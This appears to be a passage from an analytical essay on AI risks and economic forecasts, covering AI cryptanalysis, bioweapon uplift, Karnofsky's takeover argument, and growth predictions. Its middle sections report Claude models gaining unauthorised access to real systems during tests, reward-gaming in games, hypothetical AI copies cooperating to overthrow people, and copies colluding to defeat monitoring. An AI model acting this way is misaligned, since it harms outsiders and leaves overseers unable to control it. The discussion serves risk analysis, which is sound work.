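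Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI can find such weaknesses, but not that anyone has used them. A mathematical weakness may make an attack easy, or it may only somewhat reduce the computation needed for an attack that remains infeasible.

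Anthropic had announced earlier results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The announcement about cryptography the internet relies on came less than five months later, though the order of the discoveries is unknown.

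The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers. The world is already replacing its old cryptographic methods, and AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. Switching faster also can't protect secrets already intercepted and stored.

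These findings are evidence that AI can have large effects through its ability in a single field. A model can be far ahead of people in parts of mathematics without being superintelligent. The findings don't show what human-level AI could do, because a competent cryptographer would not have made them.

### Help with biological weapons

Very few people have tried to kill on a large scale with a biological weapon. One reason is that hardly anyone has both the skill and the desire to do it. Suppose 10,000 people would do it if they could, and one in a thousand of them, or ten people, has the training. If advice from AI raised the share who were able to one in a hundred, there would be a hundred such people, even if the AI provided no information beyond what an ordinary specialist knows.

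AI companies examine this danger with uplift trials, which test how much more AI helps people with a task than other available sources do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results" in these trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's safety record by listing measures that had cost it business, so he had some reason to stress the danger. But a company also has a commercial reason not to describe its product as useful to terrorists.

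Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from giving such help, and first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A developer can therefore have a working safeguard and fail to switch it on everywhere, though the gap does not show that a contractor misused a model.

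The weak-link argument is some reassurance, because an attack fails if any essential step fails, and somebody still has to obtain materials and do careful physical work. If AI only gives advice, people have to do those steps themselves, and most would do them badly. This protection would weaken as AI became better at teaching practical skills, or if laboratories became automated enough for an unskilled customer to order the work. AI has probably already increased the number of people who could make a serious attempt, but it is much less clear how much it has raised their chance of success.

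### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In all these cases, people decide to do harm. Some writers worry that AI systems might also act against people on their own, and they have usually imagined a superintelligence that could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity by outnumbering people and commanding more resources.

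Karnofsky starts with his estimate of several hundred million AI copies, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves. If the copies used their earnings and research to run more copies, they might number over a billion, and their "virtual economy" might grow as large as the human one. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. We would be right to worry about such people even if none of them were cleverer than we are.

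Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He is open about making this assumption, which many readers will doubt, and argues only that such systems could succeed. He thinks this should be enough to cause concern, since very few things could end civilisation even if they "tried". But the argument does not establish how likely a takeover is, which depends on whether the AI systems are numerous, work together, have hostile aims and can act in the physical world.

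### Would there be enough of them, and would they cooperate?

The premise about numbers is the easiest to accept, because Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of agents could soon run at once. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) calls the advantage of numbers "supernumerosity" and treats it as a way for AI to gain power without superior ability. It adds that people might also hand over power voluntarily, for example if armies let AI control their drones.

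Many copies of an AI would have to be organized before they could work together usefully, however. A manager at a trading company who received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop them from getting in one another's way. Inventions also earn little until someone has built, tested and sold a product, often after waiting for regulatory approval. The AI population would therefore probably get rich more slowly than Karnofsky suggests. But his conclusion doesn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies, because a much smaller number could be dangerous if they already ran important systems.

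International rivalry also complicates his scenario. The United States and China are competing for chips, and either government might take over the leading AI projects before they reached human level. If that happened, a single company might never run a huge population of AI researchers. But a takeover would be unlikely to make the world safer, because a government that feared coming second would have less time for safety work and military reasons to connect AI to weapons.

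Rival AI systems belonging to different companies and countries might still keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power is no protection if the systems share aims that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but it assumes the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

Cooperation among copies of a single model is better supported. They have the same weights, so each could predict the others unusually well, and developers already train models to work in teams. People still can't reliably trust one another's promises, even after living together for hundreds of thousands of years. But copies might work against each other if their owners gave them conflicting instructions. Cooperation between models from rival developers seems considerably less likely, although it can't be ruled out for models that learned from much of the same text.

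Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an attack, but thinks people might not stop it in time. He notes that in revolutions, people can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

### Would they have hostile aims?

The usual argument that AI systems could have dangerous aims is that money, knowledge and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system with a harmless goal might still seek them. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire assistants and pay for computing. If many systems sought resources on a large scale, they could come into conflict with people who need those resources or want to switch the systems off.

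The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that AI could threaten humanity only if its intelligence included the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary initial goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. This reply is especially strong for human-level AI, because humans are the best evidence of how a system with human-level intelligence could behave.

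The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that human intentions and training will shape the goals of AI systems, so facts about arbitrary goals may be irrelevant. Bales and colleagues partly accept this and recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. Eric Drexler goes further and thinks people can build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that goals help a system carry out complex tasks, so developers may build them in, or they may emerge during training. The agents of 2026 suggest that Carlsmith was right about what developers would want to build, although pursuing an assigned task is very different from seeking power for oneself.

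AI systems may learn dangerous aims even though developers choose how to train them and a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing video game, an AI system rewarded for points learned to circle and collect them instead of winning the race. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn a habit that suits only the training conditions. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

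More serious cases have since occurred outside games. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

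Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In these cases, the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The size of the search makes this result seem more reassuring than it is, because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, and Claude itself reviewed the suspicious ones.

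People disagree about how much these cases reveal about the models' aims. Mowshowitz's list of a critic's complaints includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained incidents of this kind and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration is a reasonable explanation when a model believes that everything around it is simulated. It explains the British test less well, because internet access there was intentional. The incidents show that a capable agent with no hostile aim can harm outsiders while trying to finish its task. None of them is evidence that a model wanted to overthrow anyone.

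### Would they have physical power?

AI systems without robots depend on people to run power stations, repair cooling systems and make chips. If human-level AI wiped out the human workforce before machines could replace it, the AI systems would soon stop running. Karnofsky replies that AI could act through human allies and remotely operated machines. But it would need many allies who stayed loyal, and robots able to do general physical work will probably remain scarce into the 2030s.

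AI's physical dependence on people therefore protects them better from a complete takeover than from disaster. AI systems would have to do every essential job to replace humanity, but they might cause terrible damage with access to only a few systems, which people may already have given them.

The four premises also can't be treated as independent. If hostile aims and cooperation each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of both would be 1 percent. But a fault in training could give every copy of a model the same hostile aim, and copies with a common aim already have a reason to cooperate. The chance of both might then be close to 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and Bales and colleagues find little agreement on the real probabilities. Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, some writers expect extinction by default, and others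 doubt that the risk is large enough to deserve much attention.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers now publish their own assessments of this danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, considers whether misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developer intended, could lead to catastrophic harm. The Next Web notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that they are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from more limited kinds.

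METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

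The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing, AI's limited ability, matters more than the verdict because it protects people only until AI becomes more able. A firm may feel safe leaving a trainee accountant alone with the payment system because he doesn't know how to steal from it. Once he has learned the job, the firm needs another reason to feel safe, such as his honesty or a second signature on every payment. For AI, the relevant abilities include planning over weeks, understanding how an organisation monitors its staff and concealing what it has done. Competent human fraudsters have all of these, so this protection could disappear at around human level, long before superintelligence.

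Commercial progress also weakens it, because customers will pay for systems that can run a company's accounts for a month without supervision, and such systems have to make long plans and work around obstacles. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, the automation of AI research. It found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

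Organisations have long experience with employees who could betray them. They divide responsibilities, audit the books and prosecute thieves, and most survive the dishonest people they hire. Many of these safeguards could work for human-level AI, whereas a superintelligence might outwit any control people could design. But requiring two people to approve each payment works because two accountants are unlikely to turn dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model might, so a firm would need a person, or at least a very different system, to give the second approval.

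## How close to certain a transformative effect is

Some people who expect AI to transform society talk as if only the date were uncertain. Whether their confidence is reasonable depends first on what they mean by AGI.

If AGI means AI that can do all valuable work for less than people charge, a large effect follows almost by definition, because employers would have little reason to hire anyone at today's wages. Only something like a worldwide ban could prevent it, so the main doubt is whether such AI will ever exist. If AGI instead means AI that passes certain tests of ability, such as professional examinations, it is much easier to build, but its effect is uncertain. Firms still employ accountants even though AI passed the accountants' examinations in 2023.

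Arguments about AGI fail when they switch from one meaning of the term to the other, which is easy to do. An optimist may cite test scores to argue that AGI is near, then rely on the economic definition to argue that it will change everything. A sceptic may point out that models with excellent scores have barely affected the economy, and conclude that AI able to do all work would barely affect it either.

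Even careful debaters can mix doubts about whether widely capable AI will arrive with doubts about its effect. In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to discuss AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu expected it to bring explosive growth, and Clancy did not. But some of the obstacles Clancy raised, such as a lack of robots or training data, are reasons to doubt that AI will be able to do most tasks. Others would remain even if it could, such as the time crops take to grow, audiences' preference for human performers, and the licences many professions require.

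In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how it will affect the economy. They described three possible levels of AI ability in 2030 and told respondents that adoption might lag behind. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and their median forecast was that it would lead to growth of only 3.5 percent a year around 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist, so agreement about AI's abilities would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

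### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Predictions of very fast growth are common among people who build AI. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. They reply that growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years would require five things at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of moving their spending to things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
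3. Somebody can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Moll and Imas give no such figures, but they call double-digit growth extremely unlikely, so they must think some of the conditions are much less likely than 80 percent.

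Adoption lags could keep the first condition from being met, and weak links could do the same to the second. The last two conditions may not be strictly necessary. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, growth passes 30 percent without any technological progress if AI workers are cheap enough. A fast-growing economy could also absorb a lot of damage. If cyberattacks permanently destroyed another 2 percent of its output every year, growth would fall from 13 percent to about 11 percent.

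### Who would buy the output?

The third condition raises the common worry that if machines do the work and wages collapse, firms may have nobody to sell to. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Ghosts of Electricity), Imas examines whether this could make an economy shrink.

He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, fish become cheaper, and everyone may be better off. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no wages and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

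His model of a larger economy works in the same way:

output = b / (1 − m),

where b is spending that does not depend on people's current income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60 percent of income, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With b at 38, output is 100. If AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices encourage people to buy a little more, which raises b to 40, but output still falls to about 52. To keep output at 100, b would have to double.

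The example leaves out investment, so the money that owners don't spend drops out of the economy. In reality they would lend or invest it, so Imas adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. After wages fall, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep output at its old level. If firms expect few customers and interest rates cannot fall far enough to persuade them to invest anyway, output drops to about 37.

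Investment that high is hard to imagine today, but explosive growth would require an extraordinary building programme anyway. Demand for chips, robots and power stations could replace demand for consumer goods such as fish for some years, but not forever. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty "ghost cities". It also argues that governments and central banks can correct a shortfall in demand.

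Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink. That would take nearly complete automation, owners who want nothing more, firms that see no new markets, and governments that do nothing. He doubts that all four would happen together, much as he and Moll doubt that all five conditions for double-digit growth would hold. People have also kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

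His preferred remedy is a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen, with stakes that nobody can sell. In his example, if dividends restored the share of income going to people who spend 90 cents of each dollar to 60 percent, output would be about 105 instead of 52. The demand objection therefore depends largely on who will own the machines.

Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues with the opposite problem, too little saving. Young people in this model save from their wages, so automation that cuts wages also cuts the money available for investment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. With a much higher saving rate, the same automation leaves people permanently better off. Broad ownership of capital would help in both models, because it would give people money to spend and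 assets to invest.

A lasting slump that halved output would rule out double-digit growth, but it would certainly transform society.

### Several channels, any of which could be enough

The five conditions must all hold, but a transformation of society in general could come through any of several channels. AI might transform society through its effects on production and wages, faster research, changes in who holds political power, or weapons and loss of control. Karnofsky stressed in 2016 that his forecast depended on many possible paths to transformative AI.

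Suppose each of these four channels independently has a 30 percent chance of transforming society. The chance that none does is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 76 percent. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and it may be too high for weapons and loss of control, since most attacks would fall far short of transforming society.

Neither the conditions nor the channels are independent. In the middle column below, there is a 50% chance that a single common cause decides every item; otherwise, the items are independent.

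| | Independent | Partly linked | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditions at 80 percent, all needed | 33 percent | 56 percent | 80 percent |
| Four channels at 30 percent, one needed | 76 percent | 53 percent | 30 percent |

Links of this kind make it more likely that all the conditions in the chain hold, but less likely that at least one of the channels works. If AI becomes reliable enough to automate most of the economy, it can probably automate much research too, so the first and fifth conditions would tend to hold together. But if AI stays too unreliable for unsupervised work, several channels could fail for the same reason.

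Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to hold. Faster automation would help meet the first condition, but it could make wages fall faster, which would make the demand condition harder to meet. In the extreme case, the five conditions could each hold 80 percent of the time but never all hold together, because exactly one always failed.

The choice of list also affects the answer. Someone who splits the five conditions into ten and gives each 80 percent gets 11 percent, while naming eight channels at 30 percent each gives 94 percent. Estimating how likely each condition is *given that the earlier ones hold* partly fixes this. For example, if AI had already automated most of the economy within a few years, the probability of automated research would be far higher than 80 percent.

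The two calculations are compatible because they concern different events. Double-digit growth could be unlikely even if some kind of transformation is likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's article similarly rejects the idea of sustained 30 percent growth but predicts that AI will make the future radically different.

### What informed people have forecast

Published probabilities also concern different events. The table compares Karnofsky's forecast, the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and the terms of a wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

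| Date | Who | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Will there be transformative AI within 20 years? | At least 10 percent |
| June 2021 | Davidson | Will AI drive world growth of 30 percent a year by 2100? | At least 10 percent |
| June 2023 | Besiroglu | If AI can do most or all human tasks, will growth be at least ten times as fast for a decade or more? | 65 percent |
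| June 2023 | Clancy | The same question | 10 to 20 percent |
| August 2026 | Moll and four others | Will US real GDP per head exceed its previous peak by 15 percent within a year, by the end of 2033? | 20 percent, implied by the odds |

Karnofsky was only moderately confident in his 10 percent estimate, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1 percent. His forecast is partly about what AI can do, because the detailed definition he used includes the jobs test. Ten years later, AI is much closer to doing most computer work, but his jobs test also covers the physical work that most of the world's workers do.

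Davidson estimated a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough to lead to explosive growth, and a more than one in three chance of that growth if it did. Multiplied together, these give explosive growth a chance of more than 10 percent. His colleague Ajeya Cotra put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 80 percent, which would raise the product to about 27 percent. Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance to a slowdown in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

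Economists in an earlier survey that Davidson reviewed were far more doubtful. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that GDP per head would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not asked about advanced AI.

In the 2026 bet, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Growth counts only if it exceeds the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession would not win the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll. The odds imply only that one side puts the chance above 20 percent and the other below it. MacAskill's side may need to put it higher still for the bet to be attractive, because it would win its money in a much richer country, where an extra dollar matters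 less. If Moll wins, a transformation could still happen more slowly or begin in 2034.

Most economic studies predict modest effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates. In 12 of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two, at 18 and 30 percent, come from models in which AI eventually does all or nearly all work. Those two figures follow from the models' assumptions and are not necessarily what the modelers expect to happen. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model that gives 30 percent, does not expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years.

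The 12 low estimates are also less independent than they look. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States both reuse Acemoglu's outdated figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost, so one error affects several estimates.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records, and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. When no scenario was specified, the median forecast in every group was economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year by 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts for around 2050 ranged from 3.5 percent among economists to 5.3 percent among AI specialists. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent in that scenario, and attributed about half the fall,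 or 10 million jobs, to AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that economists thought it would take years to build the necessary power stations, data centres and robot factories. Their forecasts are lower than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, even though Moll and Imas are arguing against explosive growth. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so its medians may not represent the professions well.

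People who disagree about AI's effects over the next ten years may still agree about the longer run. Eric Maskin of Harvard answered "uncertain" in a Kent Clark Center poll on AI and growth over the next decade. He added that AI would most likely raise growth very substantially in the end, but that this might take more than a decade.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for action. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes their claim that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years. They wrote that this "could" bring a larger and much faster transformation than the Industrial Revolution. Someone who gave such a transformation a 10 percent chance could honestly sign this, as could someone who gave it 90 percent. The letter is good evidence that serious economists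 think the possibility is worth preparing for, but it does not show that they expect it.

### Interest rates and interested parties

Interest rates offer an indirect measure of what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. In a standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a rate of about 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies about 16. If investors gave growth of 15 percent only a one in five chance, and otherwise expected 2 percent, their expected growth would be 4.6 percent and the rate about 5.6 percent.

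Long-term interest rates after inflation are far below 16 percent in rich countries, so investors as a group don't regard explosive growth as both near and certain. Ageing populations and government borrowing also affect rates, so rates are much less informative about whether investors see a smaller chance of such growth. Workers who feared for their wages might save more, which would lower rates even if a boom was coming, and investors could also be wrong about growth.

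The heavy spending on AI data centres suggests higher expectations of profit, but not necessarily of economic growth. An AI company could make very large profits by taking over work that firms now pay people to do, even in an economy growing at 3 percent.

Many forecasters have something to gain from their answers. High forecasts help AI companies raise money, and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those who signed the July letter. Companies that want to avoid taxes or regulation may prefer lower forecasts. Open Philanthropy used its forecast to justify a major funding priority, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of Karnofsky's main technical advisers in 2016. Academic economists have less money at stake, but many have built careers on models of steady growth.

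These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, though they predict people's answers poorly. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy when he gave the lower estimate, and Imas has done research at Google DeepMind. Moll and Imas think people err mainly by extrapolating from their surroundings. A programmer whose job has changed completely may expect the same everywhere, while a professor whose job has hardly changed may expect too little change elsewhere.

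### The remaining grounds for doubt

Being 95 percent sure of a transformation means believing there is only a 5 percent chance that anything prevents it. If there were four independent obstacles, each equally likely to prevent it, each could have a chance of only about 1.3 percent. The obstacles below are more likely than that.

Governments or the public might refuse AI. Clancy points out that new drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and accountants need licences. He expects the rules to change eventually, but only through slow democratic politics. Societies have held back valuable technologies before, including nuclear power and the genetic modification of people.

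Besiroglu replies that AI would be harder to hold back because the cost of training a model of given ability falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a ban would require surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale. Many people would also gain from evading or repealing the rules. His argument is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against licensing rules, because a hospital cannot secretly replace its doctors. Refusal therefore seems able to delay the effect on jobs for a long time, but would do less to stop criminals or rival armies from using AI.

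The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that present institutions could survive explosive growth. It compares such growth to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which would kill the passengers. Institutions might therefore slow growth down, or they might break, which would change society even more.

Progress in AI might stop before AI becomes widely capable. This would be the most complete obstacle because it would weaken every channel at once, but it concerns whether such AI will arrive rather than what effect it would have. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress a 39 percent chance. That figure now looks too high, because they answered before most of the advances of 2026, including AI's solutions to many open mathematical problems.

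War or a financial collapse could interrupt chip production and the construction of data centres. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could set AI back by years, though it would also give armies a reason to adopt AI faster. A financial crash would probably do less lasting damage, because the models and chips would still exist afterwards, just as Britain's railways outlived the collapse of railway shares in the 1840s. Both are a much greater threat to a forecast for 2033 than to one for 2060.

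Predictions of automation have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected that machines would soon be able to do all human work. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the American economy to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year from about 2002, but growth has usually been slower. Clancy adds that the computation used to train AI rose 100-million-fold in a decade, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

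It is less clear how much this record should lower today's forecasts. It is a strong reason to distrust precise dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will have a large effect. According to Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, AI hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and later accounts often exaggerate it. Those early forecasters were also predicting from machines that could do almost no paid work, whereas today's forecasters can measure AI on real jobs. Sceptics have made mistakes too. For example, AI began making mathematical discoveries sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.
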